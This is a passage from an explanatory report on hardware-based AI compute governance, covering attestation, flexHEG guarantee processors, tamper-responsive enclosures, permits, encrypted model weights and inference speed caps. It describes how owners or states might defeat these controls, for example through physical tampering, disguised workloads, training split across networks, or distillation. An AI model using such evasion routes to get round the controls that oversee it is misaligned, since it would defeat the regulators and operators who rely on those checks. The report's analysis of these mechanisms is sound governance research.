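In attestation, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with this key. The fingerprint changes if any part of the software changes. In the standard roles described in *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), the attester (here the chip) supplies the evidence, the verifier checks it, and the relying party acts on the result. In a permit scheme the relying party would be the issuer, which could withhold permits from a chip that failed the check. Attestation identifies hardware and software but does not show that they are safe. *Who Governs the Machine?* adds that a regulator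 needs evidence of an AI agent's capabilities as well as evidence that it runs on verified hardware.

### The guarantee processor

Attestation cannot stop an owner from running different software and not reporting it. In the flexHEG design, a guarantee processor blocks this. It is a small secure processor between the AI chip and everything outside it, with access to the data and instructions that pass in both directions. Its design would be open source so that rival governments could inspect it.

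Petrie and Aarne prefer an interlock, which puts the guarantee processor on the only path into the AI chip. The processor can then count, encrypt or stop traffic without relying on the AI chip's internal workings. They estimate that encrypting this traffic would take roughly 0.5 per cent of an H100's computing power for data going to the wider network, 3 per cent for data going to neighbouring chips, and 11 per cent for data going to the chip's own memory. These figures cover only encryption, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats the full effect on performance of passing everything through a guarantee processor as an open engineering question.

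The guarantee processor can check a calculation by repeating a random sample of it. It can also count FLOP across many chips, but a single running total would count some work twice. Suppose one chip does 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to a second chip, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. The correct total is 3,000, but the first chip would record 5,000 if it added the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000. Petrie and Aarne therefore have each processor keep a separate count for every chip that contributed, and send the whole list with the data. For a million sources, the list takes about 30 megabytes. Aguirre's and davidad's recursive counts need this kind of record, but the record covers only work done on chips with guarantee processors. An auditor would have to vouch for data from anywhere else, or the system could delay using it.

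### One workload from submission to decision

Suppose an operator wants to run a medium-sized model on sixteen chips, each with a guarantee processor on its network connection. The sequence below combines steps that the flexHEG reports describe separately.

1. The operator switches on the chips, which clears any data left in memory. Secure boot loads the signed firmware.
2. The operator submits the job, with a declaration of the calculations to be done and of which chips will exchange data.
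3. Each guarantee processor reads the list of chips it will send data to. It asks an outside authority to approve the connections and supply those chips' public keys. In a decentralised version, it looks up the keys in a stored table and asks nobody.
4. The guarantee processor compares the declaration with its current rules, including whether a valid permit covers the job. If the job fails, the processor blocks it and the weights stay encrypted.
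5. If the job passes, each processor creates a temporary key and sends it, encrypted, to the approved chips. A chip outside the group cannot read the traffic.
6. The model runs. The processors check samples of the work against the declaration, stop the job if they don't match, and can sign a certificate at the end.

Step 2 is the hardest. An operator can declare the whole job in advance if the model performs the same operations for every token. Many large models instead send each token through a few of their many sub-networks, selected as the model runs. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token. The operator of such a model would have to declare each operation as it happens. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this would produce about 10 kilobytes of records per chip per second, or a gigabyte per second for 100,000 chips. They recommend the method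 as the main target for ambitious research because it would be private and flexible, but say it needs significant research before anyone can deploy it.

They also describe simpler methods. A processor could classify jobs from patterns such as power and memory use, but it would sometimes block a lawful job, and an owner could disguise a forbidden one. Or the chip could accept jobs only through a software framework that offers a limited set of functions. This suits inference better than research, because an inference service runs the same few programs while researchers keep changing theirs. Petrie and colleagues suggest that authorities could also sign specific workloads in advance, such as one model running with set safeguards. The processor would then only have to recognise an approved job.

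### The enclosure and the owner

An owner who can open the server might disconnect or alter the guarantee processor. The flexHEG design therefore seals it in an enclosure with the AI chip and its memory. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors afterwards that somebody has opened it. A tamper-responsive one has sensors, such as a conductive mesh in its walls, and a battery that keeps them working when the power is off. If the sensors detect a break-in, the enclosure wipes the secret keys and can permanently disable the chip.

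Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for checking what a chip has done. Guaranteeing what it will do requires tamper response, because an owner who no longer cares about being caught could otherwise remove the controls and keep using the chip. Permits and inference caps need tamper response because they are guarantees about future use.

Either enclosure has to let out a lot of heat, up to 1,200 watts for each Nvidia B200 chip, so air or liquid must pass through it or carry the heat to its wall. Repairs are also difficult, because if nobody may open the enclosure, one faulty part can disable every chip inside unless the builder seals in spares. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems.

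A chip's owner can study it in private for months and use what they learn on other chips. They also control the chip's surroundings, including every signal that reaches it, so a regulator can't count on a remote "stop" message getting through. These designs therefore make the chip stop when its permission runs out, instead of relying on a shutdown order.

Companies trying to avoid fees or reporting would mostly look for flaws in the software and the rules, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Well-funded groups outside government could physically attack selected chips. States have laboratories that can take a chip apart, but doing this to thousands of chips would be too expensive. The survey therefore treats a state planting a weakness during design or manufacture as a greater concern, because the weakness would be in every chip produced. Petrie and Aarne think that states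 can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though they cannot estimate the cost per device.

Tampering might leave evidence, such as a broken seal, camera footage, a gap in a chip's routine "all OK" signals, or a chip that the owner reports lost and cannot show an inspector. It can also leave witnesses. For example, dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in the changes that let the company's cars pass emissions tests they should have failed.

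The number of chips an attacker must defeat depends on the control. Running large amounts of computation without permits means altering thousands of chips, which is slow and hard to hide. Stealing a model's weights may require defeating only one chip, and evidence of the break-in can't undo the theft. The same enclosure therefore protects a permit or an inference cap much better than it protects encrypted weights.

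### Updating the rules

After the chips are in use, regulators would need to change the rules and engineers would need to fix flaws. The guarantee processor accepts an update only if enough authorised parties have signed it, for example five governments out of seven. Petrie and Aarne would allow different signature requirements for different changes. Replacing the whole system might need a large majority, while adjusting a number within an agreed range, such as an inference cap, might need fewer.

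An owner could refuse to install firmware that contains a new rule. Each permit can therefore specify the lowest firmware version that may use it, so a chip with older firmware stops when its current permit runs out. With three-month permits, an owner could ignore a new rule for up to three months. Shorter permits would speed up changes but make more work for operators.

Designers could also let a chip keep working at a basic level after its permit expires. Petrie and colleagues compare this fallback to a bill of rights, because it limits the issuer's power over owners. But an authority that cannot take the fallback away also cannot force owners to repair a security flaw in it.

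### Firmware, an added module or a new chip

New firmware would be the quickest change to existing chips. Nvidia's AI chips reportedly contain 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors, and some can already access the chip's memory and controls. But the chips load only firmware signed by the manufacturer, so a regulator would need the manufacturer's help. Outside auditors would also find it harder to check firmware on a proprietary chip than on a separate open-source processor. And someone with physical access to the chip can sometimes make a signature check pass when it should fail.

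A module added to existing servers could be open to inspection and made by a different company. Petrie and Aarne favour the network card because traffic between servers already passes through it. Amazon uses its own Nitro cards as a security boundary between customers. A server's management module would be easier to replace, but it is not on the main data path, so an attacker could fake its readings more easily. Any added part is easier to separate from the AI chip than a built-in one, so this approach depends heavily on the enclosure.

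The guarantee processor would be harder to bypass if it were built into a new chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a different design, so far only on paper, that spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block performs a simple but necessary operation, such as routing data, and stops when its allowance of authorised operations runs out. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie wants the design to withstand a secret billion-dollar project to unlock at least 10,000 chips.

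Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes as tight once designers add protection against physical attacks. Because the blocks count operations without distinguishing one model from another, they could meter and stop a chip, but enforcing a rule about a particular model would still require a guarantee processor.

| Route | Published time | Published cost | Assurance |
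|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware on existing chips | 2 to 4 years, if integration is straightforward | No new hardware | Lowest, weak against physical attack |
| Module added to servers | 2 to 4 years, on the same condition | $10 million to $100 million for development | Intermediate, depends on the enclosure |
| Newly designed chips | 3.7 to 7.9 years | About 0.5 per cent of chip area for 10,000 of Petrie's blocks | Highest, if the manufacturing is trustworthy |

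The times and the development cost come from Petrie and Aarne. Their estimates for the separate parts of the module project add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts into a working system. The think tank IFP proposes a smaller programme of about $30 million over three years. It would end with a prototype shown to work in a relevant environment, which industry would then have to develop into a product. Neither budget covers installing the result in data centres. Petrie and Aarne guess that owners would tolerate an extra 1 to 2 per cent on top of normal costs for this, 5 per cent if regulations require it, and 20 per cent with high-level political support.

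The estimate for new chips allows manufacturers one to four years to change all the leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier development. If manufacturers began in late 2026, the process would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034. Controls on medium-sized models would probably take longer to take effect, because such models can run on older chips.

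### Readiness ratings and existing chips

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale adapted from technology readiness levels, which run from 1 for a bare concept to 9 for a system in use. "Currently deployable" means levels 7 to 9. "Near-term" means levels 4 to 6, where the mechanism still needs engineering work but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" means levels 2 and 3, where the mechanism is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means level 1. The ratings come from a review of literature published between 2022 and 2026, not from tests of the hardware. Each rating reflects the most advanced publicly documented version of the mechanism, and where sources disagreed, the mechanism got the lower rating.

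| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Currently deployable |
| Attestation using commercial secure enclaves | Near-term |
| Attestation that resists a state with physical access | Requires R&D |
| Proof of what a job did, from a secure enclave | Requires R&D |
| Claims verified by a flexHEG guarantee processor | Requires R&D |
| FLOP metering on the chip | Requires R&D |
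| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
| Permits enforced by hardware | Requires R&D |
| Joint cryptographic approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative |

These ratings apply to each mechanism separately, and a scheme that combines several can't be more ready than its least developed part. Most of the mechanisms were designed with training in mind. According to the survey, nobody has yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing computation at inference.

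The H100 already has secure boot, attestation and keys fused in at manufacture. It also has counters for FLOP, memory access and power use. Nvidia designed the security features to protect cloud customers who share machines, and these features do not protect the chip from physical attack by its owner. The counters are for finding faults, and firmware can access them, so their readings would be weak evidence if the owner wanted to cheat.

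Petrie and colleagues write that, as of April 2025, Nvidia's confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is using it, did not yet support jobs spread across several AI chips. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* repeated the limitation a year later, but its source was the flexHEG project, so the claim may be out of date for newer chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports that most confidential computing still runs on ordinary central processors and that most chips do not yet have full governance functions built in. It also describes a system called TALOS that prevents cloning by tying each running copy of an application to one system identifier. A permit scheme would need something similar to stop an operator from starting two copies of an approved system on one permit.

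The prototypes so far cover only some of the features needed. One flexHEG prototype measures a chip's power use in detail, which may help identify the type of workload. Other researchers have used existing confidential computing to test a model without showing the model to the evaluator or the test to the developer. In 2025, the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were working on signed records of how a developer trained a model. None of these is a guarantee processor that accepts and refuses jobs across a large cluster while sealed against its owner.

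### What a chip would report

A processor that inspects every job could become a surveillance tool. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that careless designs could help governments monitor citizens and could expose companies' trade secrets.

Under the flexHEG proposal, the chip would do the checking and release only the conclusion. Guarantee processors would produce signed receipts of what data went into a job and how the chips processed it, then combine them into a short claim, such as that a model took less than a stated amount of FLOP to train. For inference, the claim could be that an approved model ran with its required safeguards. The regulator would not need to see the weights, the users' questions or the model's replies. A chip could also confirm its rough location by timing signals to a known landmark. This usually identifies only the country,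 and the chip can delay its responses to make the result vaguer, but a landmark very close to the chip could locate it precisely.

A chip cannot report what people do with its results. If a model searches a program for security flaws, the computation looks the same whether the user wants to repair or exploit them. An issuer that wants to prevent misuse would therefore need information from elsewhere, such as customers' identities.

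Davidad originally envisioned chips that would apply the rules without reporting anything, with no authority knowing who owned them or where they were. Petrie and colleagues, who include davidad, concluded that early versions could not work this way. Some rules are too vague for a chip to check alone, and inspectors need a register of owners and locations before they can visit. An outside authority that has to approve connections, as in step 3, also learns which chips are working together.

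Firmware enforces these privacy limits, so whoever can sign a compulsory update could make the chips report more. To rule this out permanently, the designers would have to define every forbidden kind of reporting precisely and write the ban into firmware that nobody could ever correct. Petrie and colleagues think this is most likely infeasible for early versions. They say the best way to keep the spirit of the original vision is to use the chips only for verification, without forced updates. A permit scheme can't do this, because its chips must stop working when the owner doesn't comply. It could require several governments to sign every update, so that no single government could add a reporting rule, but owners would still have to trust those governments not to agree on one.

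## Encrypting weights so that they run only on approved chips

Encryption would tie a model to the chips that enforce permits and speed limits. The developer would scramble the weights with a key (a long secret number), and only hardware that had passed a check would receive the key. Companies already use most of the necessary parts to stop cloud providers from reading their models and data. A scheme for medium-sized models is harder because it must also stop the developer from giving away the unencrypted weights.

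### From the training cluster to deletion

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out principles for running a model on a machine whose owner cannot read it. Pattern Labs is a security company, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. The design uses two keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a second key encrypts, or "wraps", the data key. A key server stores the second key and never hands it out. It only unwraps data keys, and only for requests that meet its policy. The life of a model then has eight steps:

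1. **Encryption.** When training ends, the developer encrypts the weights, wraps the data key and destroys the readable copies. Up to this point the developer holds everything.
2. **Storage.** The encrypted weights and the wrapped key can go into ordinary cloud storage. The storage company can open neither, because only the key server has the second key.
3. **Request.** An operator starts an enclave on its own machine and copies the encrypted weights into it. The enclave runs a general loading program that contains no secrets, since anyone could take the program apart and find them.
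4. **Attestation.** The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys. It sends the key server the wrapped data key and a signed attestation that includes its temporary public key.
5. **Key release.** The key server checks the attestation, unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the temporary public key and sends it back. The operator's software passes the message along but cannot read it.
6. **Decryption.** The enclave now holds the data key and decrypts the weights. If the enclave is on the server's central processor, it encrypts the weights again for the trip to a second enclave on the AI chip.
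7. **Output.** The user's question can arrive encrypted and the reply can leave encrypted, so that the machine's owner sees neither. The weights stay inside.
8. **Deletion.** The operator shuts the enclave down, which removes the readable weights and the data key from its memory. The key server's administrator withdraws that enclave's authorisation. Otherwise an attacker could later start a retired version with a known flaw and still obtain the key.

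If all the holders destroy their keys at the end, the remaining encrypted copies are useless, so nobody has to find and erase them. The enclave has to decrypt the weights in step 6 because, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic note, methods for computing directly on encrypted numbers are not yet fast enough for models of this size.

### Who holds the key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key server. A cloud company's key service is the most convenient, but someone who takes over the developer's cloud account could edit the policy and decrypt the weights. A server on the developer's own machine avoids this, but the developer has to build it securely and connect it to the enclave over an outside network. The key server could also run inside the enclave, so the key never leaves protected hardware. They cite a report by the research organisation RAND that effectively requires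 this for models whose theft would be most dangerous. But some enclaves have no permanent storage, so the key might exist only in the memory of a machine that has to stay on.

Chips that cannot reach a key server need another method. *Tessera* (2026) describes one for AI chips in small devices. The manufacturer fuses a private key into each chip and publishes the matching public key in a certificate. The developer encrypts the model's key separately for each device. The model then runs without contacting a server, so nobody can refuse a later request to run it.

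All these arrangements protect a developer from other people, but the regulatory version, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls model locking, also restrains the developer. Chips encrypt the weights during training. Researchers can keep training and testing the model, but nobody can run it elsewhere until an oversight body grants a decryption key. The paper cites an estimate that model locking needs one to five years of research. It also acknowledges that locking does not stop the original developer from misusing the model internally, which is another reason to apply permits and caps to the developer's own chips.

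Model locking conflicts with the commercial design over who controls the keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone other than the model's owner who controls the key server could decrypt any weights they obtained if only software policies restrained them. A regulator with the only key would be in this position. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests requiring several parties to release a key jointly, which would prevent any one of them from decrypting the model alone. It would also let any party whose consent is necessary block a release, so choosing the parties is a political decision as well as a technical one.

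### Attaching rules to the key

The key server can attach rules to a model by releasing the model's key only to one approved program, which the attestation identifies. The program can include a filter, count tokens or block further training. To change a rule, the authorities approve a new version of the program and withdraw the old one.

Everybody involved then has to trust the program. If either the developer or the regulator builds it alone, the other cannot be sure that it doesn't leak the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mainly propose a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the published source code and checks that it gets an identical program. They also recommend logging every key release and, for particularly risky models, keeping the key server offline except when an operator needs it.

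A key server can prevent a model from running only when an enclave requests the key. Once an enclave has loaded the model, it could keep running it for months without another request. Control continues only if the program discards the key at a set time and requests it again, or if the chip itself stops when its permit runs out.

### The flexHEG proposal for exported weights

In the flexHEG design, the chips that train the model enforce the encryption. In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) suggest that if a model's training exceeds a set amount of computation, the guarantee processor should block the weights from leaving the chip unless they are encrypted for other compliant chips. No readable copy would then reach the developer's ordinary storage.

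The rule could let any flexHEG chip decrypt the weights. Anyone who owned such a chip could then run the model freely, but could not modify it without approval or remove its safeguards. Petrie and colleagues expect a second form to be more common, in which the developer encrypts the model for particular chips that belong to its partners or customers.

The receiving chips could also require a signed receipt showing that a model above a certain size had passed required tests before running it. The training chips could withhold the weights until a regulator confirmed that it had received the test results. As an alternative to compulsory updates, Petrie and colleagues consider having chips with current rules block the transfer of some leading models to chips with outdated rules, but they are unsure whether this would be enough of an incentive to update.

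A developer might avoid the size threshold by training a system as several separate networks, each specialised in some kinds of input. The networks exchange little data, so the chips could not easily detect that they belong to one system. Petrie and colleagues expect smaller networks to perform worse and suggest adjusting the limits to allow for this. Medium-sized developers would find it easier to avoid the export rule by training on ordinary chips, which do not enforce it, since the smallest runs need so few chips.

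### What developers have built

The closest demonstration so far is a joint project by the Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security, a company that builds software for enclaves. The institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (November 2023) describes a scenario in which a borrower wants to run a custodian's valuable model on the borrower's own machines but should not see the weights. The project's software packaged the model inside an enclave on an Intel central processor. It gave the custodian trustworthy readings of how much the borrower used the model, and an off-switch that the borrower could not remove.

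This system combines encrypted weights with metering and a way to withdraw permission. However, central processors run large models slowly, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that the system would also need protection against specific hardware attacks. The institute calls it a demonstrator that is "not necessarily deployable as is", and suggests that the United States could use such a system to lease advanced models to allied countries without revealing the models.

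Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper describes a design rather than a finished system, and its scope is narrower than a regulator would need. The design covers the model only while the model is running, not during training or in backups, and it treats the AI chip as a single device, leaving out the connections between chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell enclaves that provide some of the guarantees the design relies on.

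*Mind the Trust Gap*, by Biderman, Narayan and Ré, describes a research prototype built at Stanford that keeps a user's conversation with a model private from the cloud company. It ran on an H100 in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and users still had to trust Azure because part of its software was closed. The researchers say that nobody has audited the code.

### Measured slowdowns on current chips

Encryption slows a large model little when it runs on one chip. Biderman and colleagues compared models on an H100 with and without its confidential mode. The mode reduced the number of requests handled per second by an average of 22 per cent for a model with 3 billion weights and 0.3 per cent for one with 32 billion. Checking the hardware added 2 to 6 seconds at the start of each conversation. The slowdown was greater when the chip handled 32 or more requests at a time.

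Two teams measured Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in 2026. Both work for companies that sell confidential computing, so they have an interest in favorable results, but their figures differ widely.

| Study | Hardware and task | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues | One H100, 3 billion weights | 22 per cent |
| Biderman and colleagues | One H100, 32 billion weights | 0.3 per cent |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, software adapted for enclaves | Under 1 per cent |
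| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, 229 billion weights | About 1.5 per cent |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, same model | About 3 per cent |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | 10 to 13 per cent |
| Yin and Wang | B300 system, several inference tests | 13 to 27 per cent |

For *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Asad and Grunseid ran every test twice on the same machine, once with confidential mode on and once with it off, and changed nothing else. Their low figures for performance loss depend on careful configuration. With standard inference software, the loss was 30 to 40 per cent. In *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), Yin and Wang mostly report single runs because they had limited time on the B300 machine.

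Both teams trace the slowdown to communication. Arithmetic inside the B300 ran at 99.8 per cent of normal speed, but every exchange between the central processor and the AI chip has to pass through an encrypted channel. Inference software normally saves time by overlapping many small exchanges, but in confidential mode they happen one after another. Yin and Wang found that the same software ran about 10 per cent slower on a slower Blackwell chip and about 26 per cent slower on the B300, because a faster chip spends a larger share of its time waiting.

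Better software removes much of this loss. Changing one setting recovered 57 per cent of it in Yin and Wang's main inference test, which would leave a loss of roughly 6 to 9 per cent. A further patch recovered up to 92 per cent in some runs, though Yin and Wang could not repeat that result before they lost access to the machine. They also cut the time to load a model with 120 billion weights from 287 to 8.4 seconds. Asad and Grunseid sharply reduced the loss on a single chip by bundling many small instructions into one.

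Asad and Grunseid's loss of speed rises from four chips to eight because more chips have more traffic between them to encrypt. Their eight B200s have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory, enough for all 671 billion weights of DeepSeek-V3 at one byte each, so measurements on a single server are relevant to most medium-sized models. Neither team measured traffic between servers, which large training runs need. If training still lost 10 to 13 per cent of its speed across many servers, a three-month run would take about ten days to two weeks longer.

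Confidential mode now works across several chips, but attestation does not yet cover every part of such a system. In Yin and Wang's paper, the customer could verify the processor and the AI chips, but not the software that routes data between the chips. An issuer that relied on the same evidence could not verify that software either.

The smallest models in a low band would lose the largest share of their performance. A model with 3 billion weights reaches the MIRI draft's 10^22 FLOP threshold after about 560 billion tokens of training, by the usual estimate of six FLOP per weight per token. Biderman and colleagues measured a 22 per cent loss at that size. The models in Aguirre's band are much larger and would lose little performance if inference were well configured.

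### Schemes that use software alone

*OML* (Cheng, 2025) sets the goal of using software alone to control how a model is used, even after it is published for any computer. The name stands for open, monetisable and loyal. Anyone could download the model and run it locally, but each input would need a permission code from the owner. Without the right code, the model would give useless answers.

Adding a program that checks the code before the model runs doesn't work, because users control their own computers and can delete the check. The developer could instead build the check into the model, for example by changing one of its basic mathematical functions when the code is wrong, and then disguise the program. Cheng concedes that this only makes reverse engineering take more work.

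A stronger version uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer. Only the owner can unlock the answer, so nobody has to trust the chip. But Cheng estimates that this takes around 1,000 times as much computation, and it works only with whole numbers, which may make the model less accurate. Another version uses enclaves, so it needs special hardware as well as software. Cheng writes that enclaves on AI chips are not commercially available, but Biderman and colleagues had already used one on Azure.

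OML 1.0, the version that works today, helps detect unauthorized use but doesn't prevent it. The developer trains the model to give unusual answers to thousands of secret questions. If a suspected service gives the same answers, the developer can show that the service is running the model. Cheng reports that 24,576 of these question-and-answer pairs, called fingerprints, were added to a model with 8 billion weights without a measurable loss of performance. Fingerprints help the developer collect fees but are of little use to a permit issuer, because they don't reveal private use and the developer cannot take the weights back. Distillation can also remove them.

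### What encryption leaves open

Encryption protects the weights, but anyone who can use the model can train another one on its answers. Cheng argues that perfect protection is impossible against a user with unlimited permitted queries, since the answers alone eventually contain enough information to copy the model's behaviour. The owner can only limit the supply of answers. Training a model from scratch on them with 10^24 FLOP, at the usual 20 tokens per weight, would take about 1.8 trillion tokens, which a service limited to 1,000 tokens per second would need about 58 years to generate. Teaching an existing model a single skill takes far less text, so a speed limit would hardly delay it.

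Someone also has to decide who may fine-tune an encrypted model, because users cannot change the weights unless the program in the enclave allows it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that an enclave could in principle cover a model's whole life, including training, though inference is easier to deploy. If training were covered, a customer could submit its own data and receive a new encrypted model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe that an organisation that adapts a model may count as the owner of the result. It would then expect to control the new model's key, even though most of the model's abilities came from the original developer. The issuer would also need to test the new version, because fine-tuning can remove safeguards.

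The scheme fails if someone has a readable copy of the weights from before they were encrypted. A developer might keep a backup, or an employee might take a copy during training. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either training on hardened servers and destroying the readable weights immediately, or training inside an enclave from the start. An inspector cannot prove that no copy exists, so only the second option avoids relying on the developer's word. That option requires approved chips before training begins.

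Keys can be lost or stolen. If a chip's tamper response wipes its private key, that chip can no longer decrypt a model encrypted only for it. If the second key has no backup, nobody can unwrap the data key again, and the model is lost once the last enclave shuts down. More backups reduce this risk but make theft easier. Splitting the key reduces both risks. If any three of five holders can rebuild it, the key survives the loss of two parts, and a thief must steal three. But a government that can compel three of the holders can also decrypt the model.

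If a decryption key is stolen, the developer cannot make it harmless by re-encrypting the weights under a new key. Somebody may have copied the encrypted weights years earlier and waited for a way to open them, and the stolen key would still decrypt that copy.

Enclaves themselves can fail through design flaws, physical attack, tampering in the supply chain or careless configuration.

### The dispute over open weights

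If developers had to encrypt their weights, they could no longer release open weights for any model in the band. The effect depends on the band's thresholds. The MIRI draft's thresholds would include models such as gpt-oss-20b, which are small enough for universities and small companies to run. Under Aguirre's, the band would include only much larger models, and even DeepSeek-V3 could remain open.

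Research would suffer most directly, because people who study how a model works need to read the numbers inside it, change them and watch what happens, and enclaves prevent this. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list disabled debugging tools as a defining property of an enclave, and Nvidia's tools for tracing the chip's work turned off automatically in Asad and Grunseid's tests. Giving trusted researchers an enclave with debugging turned on would not solve the problem. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if such an enclave can decrypt the weights, someone could probably decrypt them outside it too.

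Published weights also let a small company build a product without asking a larger competitor for permission. With encrypted weights, it would need approved hardware and the consent of whoever controls the key. Cheng criticises a market in which customers can reach models only through a few companies' servers, because those companies can leak data, close accounts arbitrarily or quietly provide a worse service. A government or hospital with readable weights can keep running an old version of a model for as long as it likes, but if the weights are encrypted, a refused key or an expired permit can stop the model from running.

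Supporters of encryption can reply that restricting who reads the weights need not restrict who runs them. Under the open form of the flexHEG rule, a developer could publish the encrypted file and let any compliant chip decrypt it. A hospital could run the model in its own building, keep its patients' data there and check that nobody had changed the model. Cheng likewise distinguishes open access from open weights. Petrie and colleagues add that governments could otherwise impose cruder controls, such as limiting powerful chips to licensed cloud companies and requiring those companies to monitor their customers.

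This reply is convincing for people who mainly want to run a model privately, but weaker for those who want to study or change one. Secret tests inside an enclave, which Petrie and colleagues also propose, would allow some outside checks, but a researcher looking for something unexpected cannot write the whole test in advance. Approved fine-tuning inside an enclave would help companies with ordinary needs, but they would still need approval. The reply also assumes that many people own flexHEG chips, which nobody sells yet.

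Wide distribution would also make a single failure more serious. If all the copies used the same data key, anyone who stole that key or broke one chip's security could decrypt them all. If each copy had its own key, a stolen key would decrypt only that copy, but a thief who extracted the readable weights from one chip could still publish them.

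## Limits on how fast a model may be run

Once a model's encrypted weights run only on approved chips, those chips can also limit how fast it runs. The limit could apply to a single copy of the model, to a group of connected chips, to everything one operator runs, or to all operators together. Limiting speed at one of these levels can still let it increase at the others.

### Four quantities a limit could apply to

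The speed of one copy of a model is the number of tokens it writes per second. Limiting that speed would give people more time to notice a mistake and stop a model that acts on its own. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) calls for caps partly to keep AI from "operating too quickly", and warns that superintelligent systems could run hundreds of times faster than people. But an operator could get around a limit on each copy's speed by dividing the work among a thousand slow copies.

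A limit on the FLOP/s of one connected system would cover all the chips and copies that work together. It addresses very large models and large groups of cooperating copies. It misses an operator who runs several systems that don't communicate, and any harm that a small system can do alone.

A limit on one operator's total output would apply to everything a company or customer runs, wherever it runs. It would address a fraud or hacking campaign by a single party, even if that party spread the work over unconnected systems. It would not limit the combined output of several operators acting together, and it would let an operator use its whole allowance on one very fast system.

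A limit on the total output of all operators addresses effects that depend on that total, such as how quickly AI replaces workers or speeds up AI research. It would hardly affect individual misuse, because a criminal's share of the total could be tiny. Somebody would also have to divide the permitted output among the operators.

The computation a system does depends on the speed of each copy and the number of copies:

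FLOP/s = 2 × active weights × tokens per second per copy × number of copies

Active weights are the ones a model uses for any one token. The usual estimate of two operations per active weight per token leaves out some of the work of handling long texts, so it underestimates the computation used by agents that keep long records.

### Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s

The most specific proposal is a limit on connected systems. Keep the Future Human proposes that governments ban running any AI system faster than 10^20 FLOP/s, a cap that could be adjusted later. Operators would also have to report the speed of every model that runs above 10^18 FLOP/s. To avoid strict liability by staying small, a developer would have to keep a model's maximum speed at or below 10^19 FLOP/s. In one version of the plan, a cluster with fast internal connections capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would also need regular permission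 from the governor, who would receive data on its use.

The limit applies to Aguirre's Inference Compute Rate, the computation behind each new output divided by the time since the last one.

The limit of 10^20 FLOP/s equals the peak speed of about 100,000 H100 chips, at about 10^15 FLOP/s each, and the reporting threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s equals that of about 1,000. A cluster running at the limit would take 10^7 seconds, or 116 days, to perform 10^27 FLOP, which is Aguirre's cap on training. A cluster running at the reporting threshold for speed would take the same time to reach the reporting threshold for training, 10^25 FLOP.

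A model with 100 billion active weights needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so a system at the limit of 10^20 FLOP per second could write 5 × 10^8 tokens per second. That is enough to run 50 million copies at 10 tokens per second each, a little faster than most people read. The last column of the table uses 30 million tokens, the minimum required for AISI's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, and assumes that reading a token takes as much computation as writing one.

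| Limit | H100s at peak speed | Tokens per second | Copies at 10 tokens per second | Tasks of 30 million tokens per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP/s | 100,000 | 5×10^8 | 50 million | 1.4 million |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,000 | 5×10^6 | 500,000 | 14,400 |
| 2×10^14 FLOP/s | 0.2 | 1,000 | 100 | 2.9 |

These conversions assume that the chips always run at peak speed, but a chip generating text spends much of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. If a cluster reached only a tenth of its peak, an operator would need a million H100s to perform 10^20 FLOP/s. Aguirre's definition counts the computation a system uses, but his permission rule depends on the computation a cluster is capable of. A regulator would have to choose one of these measures, and the choice could change the permitted number of chips tenfold.

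A chip's speed in FLOP/s also depends on the number format. Keep the Future Human equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 100 of Nvidia's B200 chips, worth around $5 million. That implies about 10^16 FLOP/s per chip, which a B200 approaches only with 4-bit numbers. The H100 figure, however, is for 16-bit numbers. A limit in FLOP/s would therefore need a conversion rule like the ones davidad and the MIRI draft use for training.

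The definition also leaves open whether separate conversations count together. Suppose the cluster in the example serves 50 million people at once. If all their tokens form one series of outputs, a new token appears every two billionths of a second and the rate is 10^20 FLOP/s. If each conversation is its own series, a new token appears every tenth of a second and the rate is only 2×10^12 FLOP/s. The compute causal graph supports counting each conversation separately, since one person's conversation does not affect another's. But the Keep the Future Human appendixes approximate the rate by the speed of the whole cluster, which counts all the conversations together.

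### What these limits would restrain in a medium-sized model

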